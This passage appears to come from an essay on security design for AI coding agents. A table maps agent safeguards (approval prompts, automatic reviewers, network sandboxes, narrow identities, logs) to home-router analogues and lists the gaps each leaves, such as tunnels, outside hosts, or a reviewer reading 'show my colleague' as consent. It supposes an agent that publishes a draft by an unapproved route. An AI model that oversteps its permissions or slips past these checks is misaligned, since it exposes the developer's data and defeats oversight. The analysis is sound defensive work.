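| Approval prompt | Chrome's prompt about local devices | Stops it if the developer notices what the command will do |
| Automatic reviewer | None | Usually stops it, unless the reviewer takes "show my colleague" as consent |
| Network sandbox | Turning UPnP off | Stops tunnels and deployments, except to permitted sites |
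| Company-wide cloud rule | Provider's default router settings | Stops it in the company's cloud; misses tunnels and outside hosts |
| Separate, narrow identity | DeviceProtection | Stops it where the agent has no permission to publish; otherwise records which agent acted |
| Compulsory login | Bans on default passwords | Lets the site go online but keeps strangers out |
| Inventory and logs | The router's mapping table | Records it |
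| Outside scan | Scans for open control interfaces | Records it at the company's own addresses; misses most other sites |
| Inbound firewall | NAT | Stops connections to a server on the laptop; misses tunnels and outside hosts |

A company could cover most of the gaps by limiting the sandbox to a few destinations and providing one approved place for drafts, where visitors have to log in. The agent would then have an easy way to do what the developer asked, and less reason to look for another.

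A developer working alone, like the owner of a home router, depends mainly on the default settings. With Codex, the sandbox would block the tunnel until the developer approved it. With Claude Code in auto mode, the sandbox would be off, and whether the draft became public would depend on the classifier.
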